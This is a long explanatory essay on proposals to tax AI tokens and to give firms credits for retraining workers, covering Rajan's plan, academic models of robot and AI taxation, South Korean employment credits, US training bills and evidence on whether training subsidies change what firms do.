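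A tax on inputs can also cascade, so that firms pay tax on a price that already includes tax. Suppose a software company buys $100 of tokens, adds $100 of its own work and sells a claims service to an insurer for $200. The insurer adds another $200 of costs and sells its policies for $400. With a 10% tax on every business purchase of AI, the software company pays $10 and raises its price to $210. The insurer then pays $21 on that price and has to charge $431. The two firms have paid $31 of tax on $100 of tokens.

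If the insurer bought the tokens and built the service itself, the tax would be only $10. The insurer therefore has a reason to do the work in-house even if the software company is better at it. A 7.75% tax on the finished policies would raise $31 no matter how the firms divided the work.

A government could prevent cascading by taxing tokens once and exempting the services that other firms build with them. But the tax would still push the insurer in the first example towards the more expensive method.

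Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning also applies to Rajan's complaint that employers pay payroll tax on workers but none on AI. In their theory, a tax on wages is a tax on something households sell, and it makes labour more expensive for every employer. If an insurer replaces a clerk to save the payroll tax, another employer can hire her and pay the same tax, because her work there is worth at least her wage plus the tax. Her labour is wasted only if nobody hires her. Rajan's argument therefore depends on a labour market that works badly, as well as a tax system that favours AI.

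Like Rajan, Irwin and colleagues want to tax automated labour at close to the rate on human labour, but their token tax exempts sales to businesses.

### Taxing only what consumers use

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the 1971 result to tokens. They would tax consumers' use through VAT or a sales tax and exempt business use, which is the reverse of Rajan's proposal. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home would owe the tax, but a bank that used the same model to replace its call centre would not.

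Anton Korinek serves unpaid on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses and would benefit from the exemption. *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article by Korinek and Lockwood for the Brookings Institution, discloses this and says that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. The argument for exempting business inputs from tax is also much older than Anthropic.

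The two economists are mainly concerned with how governments will fund themselves if AI takes over much of people's work. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, and they expect consumption taxes to replace much of it. A permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, because it reduces what people can buy with either by a fifth. As wages shrink, the owners of AI companies still pay the tax when they spend their money. A country that imports its AI would collect less from these owners, since many of them live and spend abroad.

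They oppose taxes on the computing power behind AI even more firmly. In the Brookings article, they compare such taxes to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would keep them mainly for a distant future in which autonomous AI systems own capital and use most of the economy's output for their own purposes, leaving little for people to consume.

All of this advice is about raising revenue. Korinek and Lockwood state in a footnote that they do not analyse taxes meant to steer behaviour. Near the end of the paper, they cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who found that taxing technology that displaces workers can push inventors towards technology that makes workers more productive. When it is costly to compensate the losers through ordinary taxes and benefits, the gain can justify some loss of production efficiency. Korinek and Lockwood add that similar insights apply to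 token taxes.

They therefore object much more to Rajan's argument that a token tax would help governments that are short of cash than to his argument that it would discourage layoffs. They think another tax would be a better way to raise money. They accept that there is a case for using a token tax to discourage layoffs, at least until AI has made most human labour nearly worthless. After that, they think steering technology to suit workers would no longer help.

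### Workers who cannot change occupation

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that a government could tax every good and every kind of labour at a separate rate, which real governments can't do. A tax authority knows what people earn, but it can't easily tell how much they could earn if they tried.

Suppose a clerk earns $30,000 a year by working 1,500 hours at $20 an hour. An engineer who earns $60 an hour could make the same amount in 500 hours. If the government gives generous support to people who earn $30,000, some engineers may cut their hours to qualify. The government has to keep the support low enough to prevent this, which also limits how much it can help clerks.

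In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro show that taxing robots can ease this problem. They use "robots" for anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, which includes some uses of AI. The tax raises clerks' pay relative to engineers'. Engineers then have less to gain from posing as clerks, so the government can support clerks more generously. The best tax balances that benefit against the output lost when firms use fewer robots.

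In their model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The best tax in the 2020 revision of the paper is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028 and 0.6% in the decade from 2038. It then falls to zero because everyone who chose an occupation before the policy began has retired. The government wants younger people, who can still choose, to avoid routine work, so it gives them less reason to expect protection.

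This schedule works only if the government keeps to it. In 2048 there will be a new group of routine workers who can no longer switch, and the government then will be tempted to tax robots to help them. If young people expect such a tax, more of them will choose routine work.

The model fits only part of what is happening with AI. The tax it supports would protect established workers, but the job losses in US payroll records so far are among people aged 22 to 25, who in the model should train for something else. In the model, Rajan's two measures are also partial substitutes. If a training credit allowed clerks to become engineers in mid-career, governments would have less reason to tax the machines that replace clerks.

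Rebelo and colleagues' model doesn't support Rajan's revenue argument either. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2017 that governments should tax robots to replace the taxes paid by the workers whose jobs they take. Rebelo and colleagues reject this argument because automation increases output and total tax revenue in their model. That may not hold for AI if the profits go to companies that pay most of their tax abroad.

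### Which workers lose pay

How large such a tax should be depends on how the technology changes pay at different income levels. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula that uses these pay changes directly, so they need few assumptions about how robots work. If robots reduce low wages more than high ones, a tax on robots does some of the redistribution that an income tax can do only by weakening the incentive to work.

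The two economists applied the formula to US evidence on industrial robots from 1990 to 2007, when one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?*, an article for MIT, that they found the best tax was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. That is $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. Iván Werning said that people who want a steep robot tax are right to want a tax but wrong about how large it should be.

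The best tax rate on robots could fall as they spread, because each additional robot may do less to widen the gap in pay. Rajan instead proposes starting with a low tax on AI tokens and raising it with experience, because the tax is untested. His plan is compatible with the research on robots if experience shows that the first rate was too low. But that research gives no reason to raise a token tax simply because firms use more AI.

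Nobody can yet apply the formula to AI with much confidence, because economists have no comparable estimates of its effect on wages at each income level. It is not even clear whether AI widens or narrows the pay gap. Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers on modest pay, while language models can do some of the work of programmers and lawyers. If AI reduces high salaries more than low ones, it narrows the gap, and the same reasoning supports a subsidy rather than a tax.

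In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that the government should subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery as long as cognitive workers are better off than manual workers. Their model assumes that AI reduces cognitive pay relative to manual pay. To support manual workers, the government must stop cognitive workers from posing as manual workers to receive the same help. The pay gap makes this difficult, and AI narrows it.

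The advice reverses once AI has reduced cognitive pay so much that cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs. To help cognitive workers, the government should then tax AI and subsidise traditional machinery and manual work. The model gives neither a date for this reversal nor a tax rate. Office workers still generally earn more than manual workers, so the model probably implies subsidising AI today, although call-centre workers are much closer to switching than lawyers. A token tax charged at one rate on every firm could not account for these differences.

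These models all measure the tax's benefit by its effect on pay across the workforce, not by whether it saves particular jobs, which a 3.7% tax would rarely do.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* (2025) that a government also has reason to slow automation even if it does not care about inequality. A displaced worker may need a year or more to find and learn a new occupation. Most displaced workers can't borrow much against their future pay to cover rent and food in the meantime, so they have to cut their spending sharply.

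When a firm decides how quickly to automate, it compares what it spends now with what it will save later, discounted at the market rate of interest. For a displaced worker who can't borrow, money now is worth far more than that rate implies, but the firm doesn't take this into account. Firms therefore automate faster than they would if they valued the early years as displaced workers do. A tax on automation can slow them down while people move to new work.

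This argument fits Rajan's proposal, because he also wants to give workers more time to adjust. It applies only where the government can't solve the problem more directly, for example with better unemployment insurance or loans for people who are retraining. It also depends on how quickly AI displaces people. If the job losses took twenty years, many workers would retire before AI took their jobs, and few would need a loan.

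### Who owns the AI

A token tax could also reduce inequality by taking money from the owners of AI companies. In a later survey of policies, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect the ownership of AI to be more concentrated than that of other capital. If a government taxed AI services and divided the money equally among its citizens, inequality could fall more in the short run than under a general tax on capital.

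Growiec and colleagues expect the effect of a tax on AI services to fade away, because the share of income going to those services falls towards zero as AI software becomes abundant. A growing share goes instead to whatever remains scarce. That is human labour and physical capital if some essential tasks still need people, or physical capital alone, including chips and robots, if AI can do everything. For lasting redistribution, they prefer to tax capital or give every citizen a stake in it.

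In the short run, the result holds only if AI companies absorb the tax through lower profits. But each dollar they absorb does nothing to discourage layoffs, which is Rajan's aim. To do that, they would have to pass the tax on to their customers, because an employer that pays no more for AI has no new reason to keep its staff.

### The AI Layoff Trap

In the models discussed so far, firms that automate make themselves better off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how automating firms could all end up worse off. Faivre and Cen cite this argument as a case for a corrective tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity does to others.

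The argument starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose an industry has 100 equal firms. When one firm replaces some of its workers, those workers spend less, and the lost sales are spread over all 100 firms. The firm that cut the jobs keeps all the savings on wages but bears only 1% of the lost sales. Every other firm faces the same choice, so they all cut jobs and together lose more sales than any of them took into account.

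A firm that refuses to lay off workers still loses sales because of its competitors' layoffs, and it also gives up the savings. An agreement among the firms to avoid layoffs would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

The model measures this task by task. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so a firm saves

s = w − c

on each task it automates. Displaced workers recover a share *η* of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

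ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

With *N* equal firms, the firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of this loss.

Firms also have to pay to integrate AI into their work. Integration costs little for the easiest tasks, and the cost rises steadily as a firm automates more of them. A firm acting alone stops when integrating one more task would cost s − ℓ/N, while firms deciding together would stop at s − ℓ. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task closes this gap by charging each firm for the sales that other firms lose when it automates.

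Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage w, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of what they lose. Each task a firm automates then saves it 0.70w and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35w. With many firms, each one's share of that loss is close to zero. Firms therefore keep automating until integration costs 0.70w per task, though they would jointly do best to stop at 0.35w. Since integration costs rise steadily, they automate twice as much as they should.

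If integrating the last task would cost as much as the wage, firms automate 70% of their tasks when 35% would be best. Automating 35% would raise each firm's profit by about 6% of its original wage bill. At 70%, firms make the same profit as before they had AI, and their workers have lost about half their income.

The tax that prevents this is 35% of the wage for each task, or about 117% of what the AI costs. For a $60,000 job that AI could do for $18,000, the tax would be $21,000 a year. The tax depends on the number of firms. With only seven, it would be 30% of the wage, the same as the price of the AI. A monopoly would need no tax because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself.

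A low starting rate would do little by comparison. A tax of 10% on the cost of AI, or 0.03w, would reduce automation from 70% of tasks to 67%. It would still prevent about 16% of the industry's loss of profit, because it would stop firms from automating the last tasks they otherwise would, where automation does the most harm for the least saving.

Firms would benefit from the tax only if the government returned the revenue to them. Without a refund, the full tax would leave each firm worse off than it would be with no tax, by about 6% of its original wage bill. Rajan's option of letting firms use the training credit against the token tax would return some of the money, but only to firms that train people.

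### Why retraining only narrows the gap

In this model, retraining works by raising η, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. The table shows the case with many firms and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Income that displaced workers recover | Share of tasks firms automate | Best share for firms jointly | Corrective tax per task | Tax as a share of AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
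| None | 70% | 20% | 0.50w | 167% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 0.35w | 117% |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 0.20w | 67% |
| All | 70% | 70% | None | None |

Retraining does not slow automation when there are many firms. Each firm already ignores almost all of the sales that other firms lose when it automates, so reducing that loss does not change its behavior. But retraining makes more automation desirable, because displaced workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If retraining doubles the income they recover from 30% to 60%, the gap between actual and desirable automation narrows from 35 percentage points to 20, and the tax falls from 0.35w to 0.20w.

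The gap closes only when displaced workers earn as much as they did before. If they earned more, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. In the past, workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs often suffered large and lasting losses of pay, so there is little reason to expect either outcome soon.

The model therefore supports combining Rajan's two measures. Revenue from the tax could pay for retraining, and successful retraining would reduce the tax needed later. Several popular alternatives do worse. A universal basic income would support people's spending, but it would not change how much a firm saves by automating one more task. A tax on profits would take the same share whatever the firm decided, so it would not change which decision is most profitable.

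However, the corrective tax falls only on tasks that AI takes over from people, whereas a token tax also falls on AI that helps them. To charge the right firms, a tax authority would have to use payroll and purchasing records to work out which tasks each firm had automated.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The basic model holds wages fixed, but displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, which would make AI less attractive. If wages fell by 10% and AI still cost the same, firms would save 0.60 of the original wage per task and would automate 60% of their tasks. The corrective tax would fall from 0.35 of the original wage to about 0.32. Lower wages alone can't eliminate the excess automation, because each firm still bears only a small part of the lost sales it causes. Automation would stop only if wages fell almost to the price of AI.

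The model also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and this matters much more. In the example, a displaced worker loses 0.70w of income per task and the firm saves 0.70w. Sales fall only because the worker would have spent half of that money in the industry and the owners spend none of it. If the owners also spent half and integration cost nothing, sales would not fall.

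Falk and Tsoukalas find that owners' spending narrows the gap but does not close it under the conditions they think realistic. It barely helps when integration is costly and there are many firms. After paying for integration, firms save almost nothing on the last tasks they automate, so owners have little extra profit to spend, but the workers still lose their pay.

Firms pay the integration money to engineers, consultants and software companies, who spend it too, but this answer treats it as lost. If they and the owners both spent half of what they received on the industry's products, the full 0.35w would return to the industry and the corrective tax would be zero. They would probably spend less than that, since well-paid people save more of their income, but the tax would still be well below 117%.

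The assumption that workers spend half of their income in a single industry, such as insurance, is also hard to defend. If they spent 5%, each automated task would cost the industry 0.035w of sales, and the corrective tax would be about 12% of the cost of AI. Without the tax, firms would automate 70% of their tasks when 66.5% would be best.

Half is plausible if the "industry" is most of the economy. But then the owners, the engineers and the AI companies' employees also buy from it, which returns much of the lost spending. The model also has no central bank, which could cut interest rates if total spending fell too low. Falk and Tsoukalas expect a larger problem in an economy with many industries, because layoffs in each would reduce sales in the others. That is possible if the people who gain from automation save most of their gains and nobody borrows and spends those savings.

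The model also leaves out most of the gain from lower prices. It assumes customers spend a fixed share of their income however cheap products become, so the Jevons effect that Rajan counts on can't bring in more money. Buyers get more for what they spend when AI increases output, but the model omits this benefit because it measures how well firms and workers do by their money incomes.

The clearest sign of the trap would be mass layoffs and falling profits in the same industry at the same time. Displacement on that scale has not happened yet. In the US surveys, few firms reported job cuts because of AI, and firms that used it in many functions performed better commercially. But early adopters might do well even in an industry heading for the trap, because they save on wages before their competitors' layoffs reduce everyone's sales. Customer support would be a good place to look, since thousands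 of firms are replacing the same kind of worker at once, although even large job losses there might hardly affect those firms' sales, because call-centre workers buy very little from most of the companies whose calls they answer.

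## How would the credit for retraining work?

Rajan's training credit would pay a firm in three yearly instalments for training a worker, as long as the worker stayed employed. It would pay the most for workers in little danger of losing their jobs. If firms could use it only to reduce a low token tax, most could claim very little. South Korea already pays employers more for keeping new staff longer, and members of the US Congress have proposed several training credits, but none works quite like Rajan's.

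### A $3,000 credit over three years

Under Rajan's August proposal, reprinted in Chicago Booth Review, a firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker it trained "retains employment", whether at that firm or another. The firm might be able to use the credit only to offset its token tax.

He gives no amounts, so the figures that follow are only illustrative. A firm trains an employee and earns a credit of $3,000, or $1,000 a year. She has an 80% chance of remaining employed each year, and if she loses her job she doesn't find another within the three years. The firm therefore has an 80% chance of receiving the first payment, a 64% chance of receiving the second and a 51.2% chance of receiving the third. On average it can expect

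$800 + $640 + $512 = $1,952.

If the firm discounts future money at 5% a year, that is worth about $1,785, or 60% of the headline amount, when it decides whether to pay for the course. The firm also has to pay for the course upfront, which is harder for a small business short of cash.

An 80% chance is a low estimate for most workers, because a job with any employer counts. At 95%, the expected value before discounting rises to $2,710.

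### Does the delay prevent sham courses?

Rajan doesn't explain why he would spread the credit over three years. The delay would stop a firm from putting its staff through a worthless course, collecting the whole credit and then dismissing them. But most people stay employed whether or not their training was good. If a worker's chance of staying employed each year is 90% after a worthless course and 92% after a good one, the expected credit is $2,439 for the worthless course and $2,545 for the good one. The extra $106 is probably much less than the extra cost of providing a good course.

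Covering only part of the cost would be a better safeguard. If the credit covered half the cost, a firm that spent $6,000 on a useless course would get back at most $3,000. A firm could still profit by inflating the bill, or by claiming for something it wanted anyway, such as a sales conference.

The delay also gives the firm a weak reason to keep the employee. A firm that can save $58,590 a year by replacing her with $6,000 of tokens will not keep her to gain $1,000.

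### When the worker changes jobs

Under Rajan's proposal, a firm can keep receiving the credit after a worker it retrained moves to another employer. Employers often hesitate to pay for general skills because a competitor may hire the people they train. If the credit ended when a worker left, they would have even more reason to teach only skills useful in their own firm. Because the payments can continue, a firm loses less by teaching skills that other employers value.

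The same rule gives the firm less reason to keep her. If it dismisses her and she has a 70% chance of finding another job in time for the next payment, the firm loses $300 on average instead of $1,000. The credit rewards a firm more for making its workers employable than for keeping them on, so it does little to discourage layoffs.

All this assumes that the firm that paid for the training can still claim the credit after the worker leaves, which Rajan does not specify. If the new employer could claim it instead, the remaining thirds would act as a hiring bonus of up to $2,000, which could help a laid-off worker find a job. But firms would then be warier of training anyone, because a competitor that hired away a trained employee would also get the rest of the credit.

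If the original firm kept the right, the tax authority would have to check that its former employee was still working. US employers already report each worker's wages to the government, so this is feasible, although the firm would learn from the payment whether she had a job. Officials would also need rules for someone who was out of work for six months, or who left to start a business. The owner of the driftwood-furniture company in Rajan's example has work, but it is not clear that she "retains employment".

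Credits could also overlap, because Rajan wants firms to retrain people periodically. If a firm earned a new $3,000 credit for the same worker every year, it would be claiming three instalments at once by the third year. A government would probably have to limit how often the same worker could qualify.

### Using the credit only against the token tax

This restriction would aim the credit at firms that adopt AI, but it would also limit how much they could claim. A firm with 100 employees and a $600,000 token bill would owe $60,000 under a 10% tax, which would cover 60 credit payments of $1,000. If it trained 60 people this year and they all stayed employed, it would owe no token tax for three years, but it could claim nothing for training anyone else during that time. If it trained a new group every year, the instalments would overlap, so it could claim in full for only 20 people a year,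 or about 30 if a fifth of the trainees dropped out of work each year.

Few firms spend that much on AI. The table repeats the calculation for a 100-person firm at the spending levels that Ramp and the survey of executives reported. It counts all AI spending as taxable, which makes the credit look more generous than it would be.

| AI spending per employee, per year | $1,000 payments a 3% tax could absorb | $1,000 payments a 10% tax could absorb |
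|---|---|---|
| $143 (Ramp, median firm) | 0 | 1 |
| $2,068 (executives' survey, average) | 6 | 20 |
| $6,000 (the example) | 18 | 60 |
| $7,800 (Ramp, top 10%) | 23 | 78 |

A low starting tax rate would therefore mean a very small credit. The restriction would exclude a translation agency that used no AI and was losing business to competitors that did, even though the agency might need to retrain its staff more urgently than a software company with a large token bill.

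The restriction can also cancel the tax's effect on a firm's decisions. If the firm in the example had $70,000 of credits to use this year, $10,000 would go unused. If it then bought another $50,000 of tokens to replace an employee, it would owe $5,000 more in tax, and the spare credits would cover all of it. AI would cost this firm no more than if there were no tax. A government could prevent this by letting the credit offset only half of the token tax, or by letting firms use it against their other taxes. The second option would cost the government more.

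### Which workers would firms train?

Because the payments depend on the worker staying employed, firms would have a financial reason to train the people least likely to lose their jobs. The expected credit is $2,710 for an engineer with a 95% chance of remaining employed each year and $1,176 for a call-centre worker with a 60% chance. The government would have to offer about $6,900 for the call-centre worker to make the two equally attractive to firms. It could set higher amounts for low-paid workers or for occupations in which AI is already reducing employment, but would have to keep revising the list of occupations.

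Rajan's condition also applies to each trained worker separately and doesn't depend on how many people the firm employs. The firm of 100 could eliminate its token tax by training its 60 most secure employees and still replace ten of the others with AI.

### How would a firm prove that training was additional?

Nobody can directly observe whether a firm would have provided the same training without the credit, so governments usually compare a firm's spending with what it spent in the past. South Korea does this with its research tax credit. According to the accounting firm KPMG, a small or medium-sized company there can claim 25% of its ordinary research spending or 50% of the increase.

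This method suits a one-off expansion better than regular retraining. Suppose a firm that has spent $100,000 a year on training raises that to $160,000 and keeps it there. If the credit covers spending above the average of the previous three years, the firm can claim on $60,000 in the first year, $40,000 in the second, $20,000 in the third and nothing after that. Rajan hopes firms will make retraining a habit, but this firm would lose the credit even though it kept up its higher spending. A fixed baseline, such as spending in 2025, would avoid the problem for a few years but would become a poor comparison once the firm had grown or shrunk.

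Officials would also have to define training. Courses come with invoices and lists of participants, but people learn much of their work from colleagues, with no record of it. A narrow definition would push firms towards courses even where a few weeks working beside an experienced colleague would teach more, while a broad one would let firms claim the credit for ordinary supervision.

### South Korea's employment credit

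South Korea's Integrated Employment Tax Credit rewards hiring rather than training, but it pays in yearly instalments, as Rajan's credit would. A firm that increases its full-time staff can claim the credit for each additional employee for three years, or two if it is a large company. The instalments were equal until a reform, which mostly took effect in January 2026, made the first one smaller and the later ones larger. The table gives some of the amounts listed by KPMG, in millions of won (4 million won is roughly $3,000).

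| Employer and new employee | Each year, old rules | Year 1, new rules | Year 2 | Year 3 | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm near Seoul, ordinary worker | 8.5 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 25.5 | 23 |
| Small firm near Seoul, young or disabled worker | 14.5 | 7 | 16 | 17 | 43.5 | 40 |
| Small firm in the provinces, ordinary worker | 9.5 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 28.5 | 32 |
| Large firm, young or disabled worker | 4 | 3 | 5 | None | 8 | 8 |

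A small firm near Seoul now gets less than half as much as before for an ordinary worker who leaves after a year, but only about 10% less for one who stays for three. Rajan's credit, split into equal thirds, is closer to the old Korean schedule. If his $3,000 were split into $500, $1,000 and $1,500 instead, the firm would have more reason to keep the worker into the third year. But if the worker had an 80% chance of staying employed each year, the credit's expected value would fall from $1,952 to $1,808, so the firm would have slightly less reason to train her.

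The reform also abolished clawback, the recovery of money that a government has already paid. Under the old rules, a firm whose headcount fell within two or three years had to repay earlier credits and could claim no more. Such a firm now keeps those credits and can still claim for the jobs that remain. Firms that are cutting staff are often short of money, so clawback comes at a bad time for them. Rajan's instalments avoid this problem because the government never pays in advance.

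Unlike Rajan's credit, the Korean credit depends on total headcount, so a firm gains nothing by hiring one person and dismissing another. Medium-sized firms must also add more than five employees, and large firms more than ten, before they can claim, so the government avoids paying for some of the hiring that growing firms would do anyway. A headcount condition would stop a firm from claiming Rajan's credit for 60 trained employees while it dismissed ten others, but it would also exclude a firm that had lost customers and was retraining its remaining staff to survive.

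The South Korean government pays firms to add employees, but the same reform package also subsidises technology that could replace some of them. It made AI eligible for the country's most generous technology subsidies. Large companies can now claim 30% to 40% of their spending on qualifying AI research and 15% of their investment in certain AI data centres.

### Training credits before the US Congress

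Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a simpler credit in the AI Workforce Training Act, which they introduced in February 2026. A firm could claim 30% of what it spends on teaching employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. It would reach that limit by spending about $8,333 on one person. Accredited courses, certificates and workshops would qualify, and so would in-house teaching in subjects such as data literacy and prompt engineering (writing good instructions for an AI model). Firms could also count the wages they pay employees during the training, according to MeriTalk.

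The credit may be worth much less than 30%. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, a firm that takes it can't claim any other credit or deduction for the same expenses. If that rule covers the whole expense, a company that spends $1,000 on training gains a $300 credit but loses a deduction worth $210 at the 21% corporate rate, for a net benefit of $90. A business owner who pays the top personal rate of 37% on profits would save more by taking the deduction instead.

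The bill also addresses a different problem from Rajan's proposal. It would subsidise teaching a claims handler to write prompts, but not retraining one as a nurse because AI had taken over claims handling. Many firms will teach their staff to use AI anyway, since they have already paid for the software. The terms that FedScoop and PolicyRisk report would not require a firm to keep the people it trained.

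Senator Mark Warner's Investing in American Workers Act comes closer to what Rajan wants. It would reward training that leads to a recognised qualification and emphasise lower- and middle-income employees, according to MeriTalk. An outside body would confirm that the training took place, and the worker could show the qualification to another employer. The focus on lower incomes would also limit how much of the subsidy firms could spend on their most secure staff. Warner models the credit on the US tax credit for research.

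ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) describes a June bill from Representative Sam Liccardo that would reward firms for hiring workers for AI-related jobs as well as for training them. A hiring credit that covered entry-level jobs could reach the young people firms are not hiring.

Other bills would fund retraining without giving employers a tax credit. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), which appeared on Warner's website in July, would offer employers grants for keeping or redeploying workers if they agree on plans for doing so. A grant can help a firm that owes no tax. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use, among other things, and put the revenue into a fund that could retrain displaced workers, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.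 Such a fund could help people whose employers had closed or never used AI, but it would make less use of what employers know about the jobs they will need to fill.

### A much larger credit for moving people to new jobs

In June 2026 Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, proposed a "redeployment tax credit" in the Financial Times. It would cover up to 75% of the cost of an apprenticeship or training for a new job and up to 50% of the worker's first-year wages, according to Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers*. According to AI Directory's summary of the column, Sperling points to large employers that once offered staff another job in the company instead of severance pay.

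A credit of this size could make retraining worthwhile for a firm when Rajan's could not. If AI took over the work of the employee on $60,000, who costs her firm $64,590 with payroll tax, the firm could train her for another job for $8,000. She would be worth $45,000 to the firm in her first year there, while she was still learning. Without a credit, the firm would lose $27,590 that year by keeping her. Rajan's credit would cover only $3,000 of that loss. Sperling's could pay $6,000 towards the training and $30,000 towards her wages, leaving the firm $8,410 ahead.

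The wage subsidy ends after a year, and the firm then has no reason to keep the worker unless she has become productive enough to justify the cost of employing her. Sperling would claw back money from employers that break their commitments to workers, a method South Korea has just abandoned for its own credit.

Paying a firm for something it would have done anyway could also waste up to $36,000 per worker in this example. Sperling would therefore make employers compete for the credit. The Treasury, Commerce and Labor departments would review applications and favour joint ones from employers and their workers. Officials could reject weak plans, but the process would be slow, and large companies would find it easier to prepare a good application. Rajan's credit would be open to any firm that met the conditions. That would be quicker, but officials couldn't turn down a firm that didn't need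 the money.

A 3% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise $3.5 billion a year. That could pay for Sperling's $36,000 credit for about 97,000 workers, or almost 1.2 million of Rajan's $3,000 credits. Companies have been attributing about 60,000 layoffs a year to AI, so even a small tax could fund Sperling's credit if it were limited to those workers. That limit would be difficult to enforce, because firms would also apply for people whose jobs were never in danger.

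Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* lists a token tax as one possible source of money, alongside a surtax on corporate profits, a tax on computing and an end to immediate deductions for investment in automation. But Sperling prefers to tax AI developers and employers that choose to replace staff, and to put less of the burden on firms that merely use AI.

In the same essay, Sperling criticises policies that make help depend on why someone lost a job. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, required workers to prove that trade was the cause, and the inquiries often delayed help until long after workers needed it. His redeployment credit could face a similar difficulty, because someone would have to decide which jobs AI has affected. Sperling accepts AI-specific help as a first step, for perhaps five years, until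 governments can offer retraining to everyone who needs a new career.

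## Do training subsidies lead firms to train, and does training keep people employed?

Training subsidies have often paid firms for courses they would have run anyway. When England offered employers free courses for low-skilled staff, at most about one course in seven was training that would not have happened otherwise. Training does raise some people's earnings, but the best evidence comes from people who were poor or had already lost their jobs. Rajan wants firms to train employees before they lose their jobs. Research on workers in jobs exposed to AI is recent and fairly encouraging, although those who trained for less AI-intensive work gained more.

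### Why firms may train too little

In the 1960s the Chicago economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which many employers value, from specific skills, which are useful in only one firm. Suppose a $6,000 course makes a claims handler worth $4,000 a year more to any insurer. A competitor can then offer her almost $4,000 a year more. Her employer has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it does not recover the $6,000. Becker therefore argued that an employer in a competitive labour market will not pay for the course. It will help pay to teach her its own claims software, because no competitor would raise her wage for knowing it.

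Becker expected workers to pay for general skills themselves, so he did not conclude that people would learn too few of them. The claims handler keeps the extra $4,000 a year, so she would recover the cost of the course in 18 months and should be willing to pay for it, perhaps by accepting a lower wage while she learns. But she may have no savings, be unable to borrow, or not know which skills will raise her wage. A minimum wage can also prevent a low-paid worker from accepting a lower wage during training. These obstacles give governments a reason to help.

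But many firms do pay for general skills. King (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Publicly Financed Training in the United States*, cites estimates that US employers were spending $80 billion or more a year on training, far more than the government. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke in 1998, is that if workers can't easily move to another employer, the firm that trains them can keep part of what they gain in productivity.

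If few other insurers were hiring nearby, for instance, the course might raise the claims handler's market wage by only $2,500. Her employer could raise her pay by that much and keep the other $1,500 a year, which would recover the course's $6,000 cost in four years. It would pay for the course if it expected her to stay, and the skill to remain useful, for longer than that. AI makes it harder to expect the skill to last. An employer that thinks a model will take over her work in two years expects to get back only $3,000, so it would need a subsidy of at least $3,000 to pay for the course.

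American evidence fits this account. In *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?*, Dillon, Kahn and colleagues (2025) studied grants that 18 US states gave to firms to train their own workers. Firms were more likely to receive grants in local industries where many employers were hiring, which is where competitors can most easily poach trained staff. The average local industry had a 20.5% chance of receiving a grant in a given year, and the chance was 3 percentage points lower where hiring was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few firms. They could not see rejected applications, but the pattern was similar in states that chose among applicants and states that mostly served whoever applied first, so they infer that firms' decisions to apply explain most of it.

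### How much of the training is additional?

Even if firms train too little, a subsidy may not make them train more. Levine (2000) warned in *Employer-Provided Training*, a report for the US Congress, that firms might use federal money to replace their own, or send people on subsidised courses instead of letting them learn informally from colleagues. Levine put US firms' spending on formal training in the mid-1990s at between $42 billion and $52 billion a year. A 30% credit on all of that spending would have cost $13 billion to $16 billion a year, even if firms had provided no extra training.

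England's Employer Training Pilots show how much of a subsidy can go to training that employers would have provided anyway. Between September 2002 and April 2006, the government offered employers free or subsidised courses for workers who lacked the basic qualification expected at age 16. Most pilots also compensated at least some employers for the wages of workers who took 35 or 70 hours off to train. A typical course cost about £1,000, and the most generous pilots could add £525 in wage compensation. By September 2004 the pilots covered about a third of the English workforce.

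Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues (2006), in *Incentivising employers to train low-skilled workers*, surveyed employers in pilot areas and in similar areas without the scheme. They estimated that about 8% of eligible employers would have provided this kind of training anyway and that the pilots raised the share by less than one percentage point, so only 10% to 15% of the training under the scheme was additional. The effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, both in this study and in their later results for the first three years.

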